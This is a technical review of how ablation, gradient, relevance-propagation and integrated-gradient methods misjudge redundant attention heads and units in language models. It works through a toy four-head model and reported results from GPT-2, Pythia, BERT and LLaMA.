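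Larger models may also have more alternative routes to the same answer. Makou and colleagues ran each circuit search three times, using different prompts of the same kind. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, 68–73% of the connections appeared in all three circuits. In the largest, with 1.4 billion, only 21–27% did. The circuits were still interchangeable, achieving 99.0–101.7% of their original accuracy on each other's test prompts. Greater redundancy in larger models would explain this, but the search could also be picking different subsets of connections from a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues point out that telling these explanations apart would require ablating several of the circuits in the same model.

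## Why does removing one unit at a time miss redundant units?

Consider a model with four heads, A, B, C and D, whose gates are a, b, c and d. A and B do the same job, which is worth 10 points, and either of them is enough. C does a separate job worth 4 points, and D does nothing. The model's performance is

v = 10(a + b − ab) + 4c.

The −ab term stops the 10 points from counting twice when A and B are both on. The intact model scores 14, and the model with no heads scores 0.

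| Head | Loss when removed from the intact model | Gain when restored to the empty model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Removing one head at a time ranks C first and gives A and B the same score as the useless head. The four losses add up to 4, but removing all four heads together produces a loss of 14.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, describe the same problem for image features and suggest that equal credit for equivalent features might be more desirable. They call a feature null only if removing it makes no difference in any combination of the other features. D is null, but A isn't, because removing A causes a 10-point drop once B is gone. For any one head, the other three can be on or off in eight combinations, and removing that head alone tests only the combination in which all three are on.

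The ranking can also be wrong when heads overlap only partly, as real ones usually do. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% for how much of the lost performance backup heads recover. If B could recover only 7 of A's 10 points, performance would be 10a + 7(1 − a)b + 4c. Removing A would lower performance by 3 points and removing C would lower it by 4, so A would rank below C even though A supplies 10 of the intact model's 14 points.

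### Single effects and interactions

Let Δ(M) be the damage from removing a set of units M, so that Δ(M) = v(N) − v(N∖M). The interaction between A and B is the part of their joint damage that their separate removals don't explain:

I(A,B) = Δ({A,B}) − Δ({A}) − Δ({B}) = 10 − 0 − 0 = 10.

The Möbius transform extends this to sets of any size. For a set T, it adds and subtracts the damage from each subset S of T:

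I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) Δ(S),

where |T| and |S| are the numbers of units in the sets. For a single unit, I is simply the damage from removing it alone. Adding up the terms for all the non-empty subsets T of M gives back the joint damage exactly:

Δ(M) = Σ I(T).

In the four-head model, the only nonzero terms are I(C) = 4 and I(A,B) = 10. Removing one unit at a time measures only the terms that contain a single unit, so it misses the 10 points that A and B supply, which are all in I(A,B).

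In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply this expansion to a model's logits. They report that in GPT-2 small, removing three heads together with their eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, so interactions accounted for almost half of the joint damage.

Testing every pair of heads wouldn't solve the problem in general. If a third head could also do A's job, removing any two of the three would have no effect, and the 10 points would appear only in the term that contains all three. BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

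### A dormant backup can look like a useless head

Gong and colleagues show that a whole class of scores computed on the intact model can fail to separate units like B and D. They call a score "intact-state" if it depends only on three facts about a unit in the unmodified model: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of removing the unit alone. They prove in Proposition 1 that a model can contain a backup and an irrelevant unit for which all three facts are identical, even though the backup affects the output once certain other units are removed and the irrelevant unit never does. Every intact-state score therefore gives the two units the same value.

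The proof constructs such a model. Let q be 1 when the primary units are present and 0 when they are absent. The backup has activation x and the irrelevant unit has activation y, and both activations are 1. The output contains the term

q + (1 − q)x,

and y doesn't appear in it at all. While the primary units are present:

1. Both activations are 1.
2. The derivative with respect to x is 1 − q = 0, and the derivative with respect to y is also 0.
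3. Setting x to 0 leaves the term at 1, and setting y to 0 changes nothing.

Without the primary units, q is 0 and the term equals x. The backup now supplies everything that they supplied before.

The four-head model has the same form, because 10(a + b − ab) equals 10[a + (1 − a)b]. The derivative with respect to b is 10(1 − a), which is 0 when A is fully on and 10 when A is removed. A gradient from the intact model therefore can't distinguish B from D either.

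Proposition 1 shows that this failure can happen, but not that it is common. The failure requires the backup to be completely inactive on every input the researcher tests. If A worked on only 90% of prompts and B covered the rest, removing B would lower performance by 10 points on a tenth of the prompts, or 1 point on average, and B would rank above D.

The proposition also applies only to scores that treat each unit separately. In Gong and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, a score based on which heads are active together identified the documented backups almost as well as their own method, which measures how much a head's effect grows when other heads are removed. Relationships between heads can reveal some redundancy that individual scores miss.

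### AND and OR arrangements

Heimersheim and Nanda compare interchangeable heads to an OR gate, in which a later unit works if either head supplies its input. In an AND gate, the later unit needs both, as in the "Nobel Peace" circuit described earlier. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which the contributions simply add up. For two heads that are worth 10 points together, the three arrangements give these results:

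| Arrangement | Performance | Loss from removing one head | Gain from restoring one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 10(a + b − ab) | 0 | 10 |
| AND | 10ab | 10 | 0 |
| ADDER | 5a + 5b | 5 | 5 |

Activation patching has the same asymmetry. Noising copies an activation from a corrupted run, where the model fails, into a clean run, where it succeeds. Denoising does the reverse. Noising one of two heads breaks an AND gate but not an OR gate, because the other head is still clean. Denoising one head restores an OR gate but not an AND gate, because the other is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two experiments aren't mirror images of each other. Chen and colleagues argue more formally that both can recover complete ADDER gates, but that of the two, only noising can recover complete AND gates and only denoising can recover complete OR gates. Most methods for finding circuits use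 noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates.

Searches differ in how many redundant units they miss. A greedy search goes through the connections between units one at a time and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. If the same procedure were applied to the heads of the four-head model, starting with A, it would remove A because the score wouldn't change. Removing B would then lower the score by 10 points, so the search would keep B. It would also keep C and remove D. The resulting circuit, B and C, scores the full 14 points, so it is faithful in Chen and colleagues' terms. But it isn't complete, because A can still supply 10 points when B and C are removed from the intact model.

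A search that started with B would have kept A instead. Makou and colleagues suggest that choices like this explain why their repeated searches found different but interchangeable circuits. A method that scores all connections with gradients from the intact model would find neither A nor B, because both derivatives are zero.

Chen and colleagues propose running both a noising search and a denoising search and comparing the results. They classify connections found only by noising as parts of AND gates, those found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and those found by both as parts of ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. Otherwise, one search drops some of the ADDER connections that the other keeps, and the comparison misclassifies them.

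Some arrangements don't fit any of these types. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy circuit in which three units output x₂, x₁ and x₁. The circuit combines them with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the answer is always x₂. Removing any one unit breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct. Single removal therefore makes both copies look indispensable, although the circuit works without the pair. Two heads could behave this way if one raised a logit by 10, the other lowered it by 10, and the researcher measured how far the output moved from its original value.

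### Damage from the replacement value

The value that replaces a unit's output can also make a useless unit look important. Suppose D outputs the same vector on every input. This vector carries no information about the input, but later layers have adapted to its presence in the residual stream. Setting D to zero might then lower performance by 3 points, which would rank D above A and B. Replacing D's output with its average would change nothing, because the average of a constant is that constant.

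*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from other inputs, citing an argument that both zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that can actually occur. But a realistic value can still be wrong for the input in question. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values for attention neurons, the individual entries of the vectors that heads compute before their output matrices. They removed half of these neurons at random from Mistral 7B, a language model that predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact:

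| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The neuron's most common value | 51.3% |
| Its average | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Its value on random or generated text | 17.9–27.0% |

Each method removed the same share of neurons, so most of the extra damage in the last row probably came from the inserted values. The best constant also varied between models. In a vision transformer, the three constants gave statistically indistinguishable results. In RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, the most common value worked best with half of the neurons removed. With 90% removed, however, it gave an accuracy of only 6.4%, compared with 11.2% for zero.

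Values from a closely matched prompt do less damage, because most of the information they pass to later layers is still correct, but they also narrow what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This identifies units that distinguish the two people, but not units that detect that the answer should be a country, since those do the same thing on both prompts. A unit can therefore score zero in this experiment without being useless or redundant.

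The optimal constant of Li and Janson works without matched prompts. For a unit whose output is set to a, they choose the value

a* = the a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact model's output on a random input X, M(X, a) is the output with the unit held at a, and L measures the difference between them. They start from the unit's average and improve it by gradient descent. They also prove that no replacement value chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. If the replacement is random, its expected damage is an average over the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

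In the comparison described earlier, on the prompts about Mary and John, the optimal constant caused a median of 17.7% as much damage as values from randomly chosen prompts. It caused 88.9% as much damage as values from prompts that differed only in the names. The choice of replacement values also matters when many connections are removed at once. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections and ablated the rest, their best circuit with optimal constants had 88% lower loss than their best circuit with values from random prompts.

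Optimal ablation reduces false damage, but it can't uncover redundancy. It never does more damage than ablating with zeros or averages, so a head that scores 0 with either of those also scores 0 with the optimal constant. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for a task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because redundancy wastes computation. The backup heads that researchers have documented in GPT-2 small, on the same kind of prompt, are evidence against this unless the task is too simple.

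Li and Janson also discuss training a model with dropout so that later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a unit is missing. Zero ablation would then cause little false damage, but they too expect dropout to increase redundancy.

### Sampling noise

Small losses are also hard to measure. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.3 percentage points for an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 examples. If a researcher tested the intact and ablated models on separate sets of this size, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.8 points.

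Testing both models on the same examples reduces the error considerably, because only examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong add noise. If an ablation turns 12 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 0.4 points, with a standard error of about √20/1,000, or 0.45 points. This is a quarter of the earlier error but still larger than the drop.

Testing many heads adds to the problem. If none of BERT's 144 heads mattered, a test at the 5% significance level would still flag about seven of them by chance. The order of the heads at the bottom of a single-removal ranking may therefore be mostly noise. A larger test set can reveal small effects, but it can't distinguish A and B from D, because the true loss from removing any one of them on its own is 0.

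### The case for single removal

Single removal is right about A and B. Removing either head alone doesn't lower performance, which is what an engineer who plans to cut just one head needs to know. Li and Janson want to measure the best performance that the model could have achieved without a given component, and for A this is the full 14 points. Khakzar and colleagues consider equal credit desirable in an explanation, but a necessity score can be correct without it. Single removal also takes little compute, since each test input needs only one run per unit plus one run of the intact model. With a suitable replacement value and enough examples, a high score shows that the rest of the model can't fully make up for the loss of that unit.

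A unit with a score of 0 may still do something, and the effect of removing several units may differ from the sum of their single scores. Removing all the units with near-zero scores together tests for this and takes little compute. In the four-head model, removing A, B and D together lowers performance by 10 points, so at least two of them must be able to replace each other, and further removals can show which ones.

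## Why do gradients misjudge heads and units?

Measuring each unit's effect by removing it takes a separate run per unit. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla computes 2.7 billion neuron activations, so testing them all would take 2.7 billion runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AtP* to explain the appeal of gradients, which can estimate every unit's effect from a few passes through the model.

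A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the intact model, but removing a head or unit is a large change, so a gradient-based estimate of the removal's effect can be wrong. Even an accurate estimate can give a redundant unit a score of 0, because removing that unit alone has no effect. A better approximation can correct a wrong estimate, but it can't reveal redundancy that removing one unit at a time also misses.

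### The gate-gradient score

Michel and colleagues score a head h by how sensitive the loss L is to the head's gate:

I(h) = E|∂L/∂gₕ|,

where E is the average over examples and all gates are fully open. Because they replace removed heads with zero, the chain rule gives an equivalent form in terms of the head's output oₕ:

I(h) = E|oₕ · ∂L/∂oₕ|.

One forward and one backward pass per example yield the scores of all heads.

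They found the absolute value crucial. Without it, a head that raises the loss on half of the examples and lowers it on the other half could score 0. This may be one reason why their gradient ranking worked better for pruning than ranking heads by removing them one at a time, which lets these effects cancel out over the test set. The two rankings also used different metrics, with gradient scores based on the loss and removal scores based on accuracy or BLEU.

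They then normalise the scores within each layer, dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores. If all 16 heads in a layer are equally important, each gets 0.25, however much the layer matters. The final ranking therefore partly reflects how a head compares with the other heads in its layer.

In the four-head model from the previous section, where v = 10(a + b − ab) + 4c, this score is 4 for C and 0 for A, B and D. These scores equal the losses from removing each head alone, because v is linear in each gate when the others stay fixed. In a real model, performance usually changes nonlinearly as a gate closes, so the gradient can differ from the true effect of removal.

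### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, applies the same idea to activation patching. Let x be a unit's activation on the clean prompt, x′ its activation on a contrasting prompt, and M the metric. The estimated effect of replacing x with x′ is

(x′ − x) · ∂M/∂x,

with the derivative taken on the clean prompt. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the derivatives for every unit. If x′ is zero and M is the loss, the absolute value of this estimate, averaged over examples, is the gate-gradient score.

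The estimate is exact if the metric is a linear function of the activation. Otherwise it has an error, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) divides into a dominant quadratic term and a cubic remainder.

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact activation patching in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. At every token position, they scored each MLP neuron and, separately, each head's query, key, value and output. They looked mainly for false negatives, units with a large true effect but a low estimated rank. False positives are easier to handle because researchers can patch the top-ranked units exactly and discard those that have no effect. They found two common causes of false negatives and corrected for them in a method called AtP*.

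### Saturated attention

One cause is the softmax that turns attention scores, which are scaled dot products of queries and keys, into attention weights. Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, and the first token's score is 10 higher than the second's. The first token's weight is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99995. If patching the query reverses the gap, the weight falls to about 0.00005, a change of −0.9999.

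The softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.99995 × 0.00005, or about 0.000045. Multiplying this slope by the change in the gap, −20, gives a linear estimate of −0.0009, which is about 1,100 times too small.

Gradients also understate how much a head could attend to tokens it currently ignores. A small attention weight α becomes large only after the token's score rises by about log(1/α), which is about 10 for a weight of 0.00005. The derivative at the starting point barely reflects the change that such a rise would produce.

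AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly. For a query, it combines the query from the contrasting prompt with the keys from the clean one and applies the softmax. It then multiplies the resulting change in the weights by the metric's derivative with respect to them. AtP* handles keys the same way, but it still uses a linear estimate for everything after the softmax. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

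In Pythia-12B, many of the badly underrated units were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights considerably, and this correction produced most of the improvement for attention units. However, it applies only to the query or key being patched. If an earlier head acts by changing a later head's query, the earlier head's output is still scored with the ordinary gradient, which passes through the later head's saturated softmax.

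### Effects that cancel out

The other cause is cancellation. A unit's total effect is the sum of its direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the linear estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, giving −9.975, the estimated total is 0.025, a twentieth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which removes any indirect effect that passes through that layer. The final score is

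(1/(L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|,

where L is the number of layers. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the unit's own layer also removes its direct effect.

Suppose the unit in this example is in the first of four layers, and its indirect effect passes only through the third. Dropping the four layers in turn gives estimates of 0, 0.025, 10 and 0.025, so the score is 10.05/3 = 3.35. This is far above the true effect of 0.5, but an overestimate does little harm if exact patching follows. The unit now ranks high enough for someone to test it.

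GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most underrated neurons in Pythia-12B. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of them. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect, so cancellation is a good explanation for these two. The third had no direct effect, so its ratio provides no evidence of cancellation, although its indirect effects may have cancelled one another.

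Even with both corrections, a small minority of important units were still badly ranked. Cancellation depended on the particular prompts, so GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts, the softmax correction alone for attention units over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. They tested only a few sets of prompts and compared ranks rather than effect sizes.

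Attribution patching can fail completely in other settings. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of only 0.089, which was not statistically significant. Attribution patching predicted that changing the directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the true effect was negative. This comparison covered layers rather than single heads or neurons. Nanda had suspected that the method would be less accurate for larger components, since replacing more activations causes a larger non-linear change.

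### Normalisation and products

A related family of methods calculates gradient times input, x · ∂f/∂x, where f is the output to be explained. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), such scores should be conserved, meaning that each layer passes down as much relevance as it receives from the layer above. If a layer loses or creates relevance, scores on either side of it aren't comparable. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) shows that gradient times input breaks this conservation rule in layer normalisation and in attention heads.

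Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its input and divides by √(ε + Var), where Var is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the input leaves the output practically unchanged. The derivative in the direction of the input is therefore almost 0, and so is the sum of x · ∂f/∂x over the input's entries. Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of relevance that survives is

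1 − Var/(ε + Var).

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about 0.001% survives.

In an extreme case, one head could supply the entire vector that enters the normalisation. Halving the head's output would then change almost nothing, so its gate derivative would be close to 0. But removing the head completely would delete the vector, so exact single removal would detect this head.

Ali and colleagues treat layer normalization's divisor as a constant in the backward pass. This leaves the model's output unchanged and credits each contribution at the current scale. How well that credit predicts the effect of a real intervention depends on the replacement value. Kramár and colleagues cite Nanda's observation that activations on two prompts tend to have similar lengths even when they point in different directions. When the lengths are similar, the divisor stays about the same. Zeroing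 a large contribution, however, can shrink the divisor and enlarge everything that remains, a form of self-repair that a constant divisor ignores.

Gradient times input can misjudge attention heads because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the values. For a product uv, the method assigns uv to u and uv again to v. If u is 2 and v is 3, the product is 6 but the scores add up to 12. Chefer and colleagues prove that adding two inputs conserves relevance but multiplying two matrices generally doesn't. Their rescaling of the scores, described earlier, restores the total. Ali and colleagues show that in a whole attention head, the size of the error depends on how the attention scores vary with the token vectors. Some heads can therefore receive too much relevance and others too little.

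Researchers have proposed two main ways to handle the product. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead divides the relevance between the weights and the values (*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, 2025). In the example, treating one factor as a constant would give it 0 and the other factor 6, while an equal split would give each 3.

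An equal split would solve the four-head problem if the redundancy appeared as an explicit product. Gradient times gate for A is 10 − 10 = 0, where the second 10 comes from the term 10ab. Halving the derivative of that term gives A a score of 10 − 5 = 5. B also gets 5 and C gets 4, so the scores add up to the full 14 points. But the rule applies only to products in the model's architecture. If A and B can replace each other because of what a later head or MLP computes from their outputs, there might be no such product to split.

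Holding the attention weights constant hides any head that affects the answer only by changing where a later head attends. Such a head acts through the later head's queries or keys, which receive no relevance under this rule, so it scores 0 even though removing it would do damage. AttnLRP does send relevance through the softmax, but according to a derivation in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), it uses the softmax's ordinary derivative, so saturation remains a problem.

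Ali and colleagues tested their rules by restoring a text's most relevant tokens first and measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, gradient times input scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. The normalisation rule accounted for most of the improvement, at least for ranking input tokens.

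Voita and colleagues had already used relevance propagation to score heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). They propagated relevance back from a translation model's output to the encoder layer whose heads they wanted to compare.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with attribution patching. It keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient. Its rules hold attention weights and normalisation divisors constant and halve the gradient through multiplicative gates in MLPs. They also treat part of activation functions such as GELU as constant. GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and holding that factor constant makes the derivative Φ(x). The input times the derivative then equals the function's output, so the step conserves relevance.

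Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, which they take as a sign that the attention rules need more work. One possible reason is that treating attention weights as constant hides any effect on where later heads attend.

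### Softmax redistribution

Suppose a head attends to three positions with attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The attention weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, so the head's output is 0.997. If we remove one of the first two positions from the softmax, almost all of its weight moves to the other, and the output is still 0.993. If we remove both, the output is 0.

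Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *GIM*. The redundancy is between two positions that a single head reads, not between two heads, but it still affects the ranking of heads because an earlier head that helps raise one of the two scores will appear almost useless.

The gradient is also small. The derivative of the output with respect to an attention score is the position's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the head's output. For either of the first two positions, this is 0.498 × (1 − 0.997), or about 0.0017. Edin and colleagues prove that the derivative approaches 0 whenever all the positions with substantial weight have similar effects on the output. AtP* wouldn't raise the score by recomputing the softmax, because removing one position actually changes the output by only about 0.003.

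GIM (gradient interaction modifications) leaves the forward pass unchanged but calculates the softmax derivative at a higher temperature, dividing the attention scores by a number greater than 1 to spread the weights more evenly. Edin and colleagues used a temperature of 2, so the scores in the example become 2.5, 2.5 and 0. The weights are then about 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the output would be 0.961. The same expression for the derivative now gives 0.480 × (1 − 0.961), or about 0.019, which is eleven times the earlier result. (Dividing by the temperature, as the chain rule strictly requires, would halve this.) The derivative is larger because the third position, whose value differs from the other two, now gets more weight.

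GIM also holds the normalisation divisors constant and halves gradients where attention weights multiply values, where queries multiply keys, and at the multiplicative gates in MLPs.

To test whether redistribution happens in practice, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest attention scores in a head, separately and together. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. They measured the effect within the attention layer rather than on the model's final output, so that other parts of the model could not compensate. The experiment therefore shows that the redundancy exists, but not how much it affects the final output.

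They then compared GIM with other gradient methods on seven models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families. For ranking input tokens, GIM had the best results on most combinations of model and dataset, though AttnLRP won several. One of their measures is the average share of the output lost as the top-ranked tokens are removed. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the figures for two of the models were:

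| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.51 |

GIM was clearly the best method for internal components in the early layers of LLaMA-3.2 1B, but integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late layers. The comparison used AtP* with only its softmax correction, not GradDrop.

Holding the divisors constant and halving the products brought substantial gains in every model. The temperature change helped most models further but sometimes hurt Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models'. Edin and colleagues couldn't explain this with confidence. They also acknowledge that the temperature change may help for reasons unrelated to redundancy. For example, a temperature of 2 would raise the softmax slope of the saturated head described earlier from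 0.000045 to about 0.0066, even though its two tokens needn't be interchangeable.

They would give redundant components a high score, but give no credit to a component that starts to contribute only after another has been removed. They defend the high score with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either bullet would have been fatal, both soldiers are responsible. The performance function of the four-head model doesn't show which case applies to A and B, because 10(a + b − ab) is the same whether both heads are active together or B starts working only when A is gone.

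### Correct estimates of zero

Kramár and colleagues judged every estimate against the exact effect of patching one unit. By that standard, a score of 0 for A is correct. They acknowledge that later components can compensate for a patched one, which could produce further false negatives that they didn't count.

They expect GradDrop to help somewhat with such cases. Suppose A adds 10 points directly to the output, and B, in a later layer, adds 10 points only if A is missing. A's direct effect of 10 and its indirect effect of −10 through B cancel in the full gradient. Dropping B's layer from the gradient leaves the direct effect of 10, but the average in a 12-layer model is 10/11, or about 0.9. C, with a direct effect of 4 and no indirect effect, scores 4 and still ranks above A. B scores 0 whichever layer is dropped, because A stays on.

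Kramár and colleagues also propose a check for units that their method has missed. It patches random subsets of the lower-ranked units and, for each unit, compares the subsets that include it with those that don't. If units don't interact, this gives an unbiased estimate of a unit's single effect. But if every head in the four-head model had a probability p of removal, the estimate for A would be 10p, because removing A matters only in runs that also remove B. For their purpose, this is a bias that a small p keeps small, but it is also a sign of redundancy.

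Adding up gradient scores doesn't help either. A linear estimate of the loss from removing A and B together is the sum of their separate estimates, 0 + 0, but the true loss is 10. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a single activation, that to first order the effects of patching its orthogonal parts always add up to the effect of patching the whole.

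The result depends on where the researcher takes the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes RelP's gradient on the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one, which corresponds to copying clean activations into a failing run. In the four-head model, this means taking the derivatives with every gate closed, which gives 10 for A, 10 for B, 4 for C and 0 for D. These values equal the gains from restoring each head to the empty model. This method ranks A and B first, but it would give 0 to both heads of an AND gate, since neither has any effect while the other is closed.

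## Do integrated gradients and second-order corrections repair the ranking?

In the four-head model, the derivative for A is 0 when every gate is open and 10 when every gate is closed. Two methods use more information than a single derivative. Integrated gradients average the derivative over many intermediate states. Second-order corrections estimate how the derivative changes as the activation moves away from its starting value.

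### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to score input features. The method compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output. As α rises from 0 to 1, all the features move together in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral.

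Their example is the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. The average derivative between 0 and 2 is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct difference of 1. Averaging the slope also works for the saturated head in the previous section. Its attention weight changed by −0.9999, but the linear estimate was −0.0009. Averaging over ten evenly spaced steps gives −1.002.

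The scores of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. To score heads instead of input features, a researcher can apply the formula to the heads' gates, with all gates closed as the baseline and all gates open as the input.

### The path decides the score

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show that other paths also satisfy completeness but divide the total differently. In the four-head model, the derivative with respect to A's gate is 10(1 − b), so A's score depends on how far B's gate is open while A's gate moves:

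- **Only A's gate moves, with B's fully open.** The derivative is 0 at every point, so A scores 0.
- **All gates open together.** The derivative is 10(1 − α), which averages 5. A and B score 5 each and C scores 4, for a total of 14.
- **A's gate opens completely before B's starts to move.** A scores 10 and B scores 0.

When only one gate moves, the integral always equals the effect of removing that head alone, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

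Opening all the gates together ranks A and B above C. However, it also gives 5 to each head of an AND gate, since the derivative of 10ab is 10b, and 5 to each head of an ADDER gate. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether one of the two heads can be removed safely.

Integrated gradients scores also depend on how the model behaves when gates are partly open. Suppose A and B contribute 10 × min(1, 2a + b). When each gate is fully open or closed, this function matches the OR gate. But along the straight line, performance stops rising at α = 1/3, where A has received 6.7 points and B 3.3. Averaging over the two orders in which the heads could be switched on would give each head 5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar conflict for min(x₁, x₂) and call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

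Integrated gradients uses a straight-line path because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with the same role and the same values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep the method's remaining properties. Several proofs single out the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

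### Scaling the attention of one layer

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied integrated gradients to BERT's attention weights. For head h, they compute

Attrₕ = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ dα,

where A contains the attention weights of all the heads in one layer, Aₕ contains those of head h, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. At α = 0, no token in that layer attends to any other. Hao and colleagues use 20 steps. The result is a score for every pair of tokens, and they take the highest one as the head's score before averaging over examples.

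Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, write the formula with layer numbers, which makes explicit that only one layer's heads are scaled at a time. All the other layers keep their full attention weights. Applied to the gates of the four-head model, the choice of path gives A these scores:

| Gates that move together | A and B in the same layer | A and B in different layers |
|---|---|---|
| A's gate only | 0 | 0 |
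| All gates in A's layer | 5 | 0 |
| All gates in the model | 5 | 5 |

Self-attention attribution can therefore reveal redundancy within a layer but not between layers. This is a serious limitation if heads in different layers can replace one another, as the pruning results of Michel and colleagues suggest.

On four datasets, Hao and colleagues pruned BERT's heads in order of score. Their ranking worked much better than one based on removing heads one at a time, and about as well as the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with 10% of the heads left was about 60% under their ranking and about 40% under the gradient score. But the two scores differ in more than the integration path. Hao and colleagues' score keeps only a head's highest-scoring connection, while the gradient score uses the derivative of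 the loss, so the gain may have nothing to do with redundancy.

Guo and Sheridan argue that scores computed once go out of date as soon as pruning starts, as B's gradient does in the four-head model once A is gone. They recompute their own gradient-based score after each removal, and BERT's accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08% when about 20% of its heads were left. They compared this method with random pruning and with a score based on how spread out a head's attention is, but neither comparison isolates the benefit of recomputing.

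### Interpolating the whole input

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses integrated gradients to find circuits. It extends edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to the connections between components. EAP multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. The new version, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts' token embeddings.

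Every blend passes through the whole model, so heads in all layers change together. If the outputs of A and B both change steadily between the two prompts, this path can expose their redundancy even when they are in different layers. But the number of steps affects the result. The last of the five blends is the clean prompt, and none is fully corrupted, so in the four-head model the derivatives for A would be 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. These average 4 instead of 5, which ties A with C.

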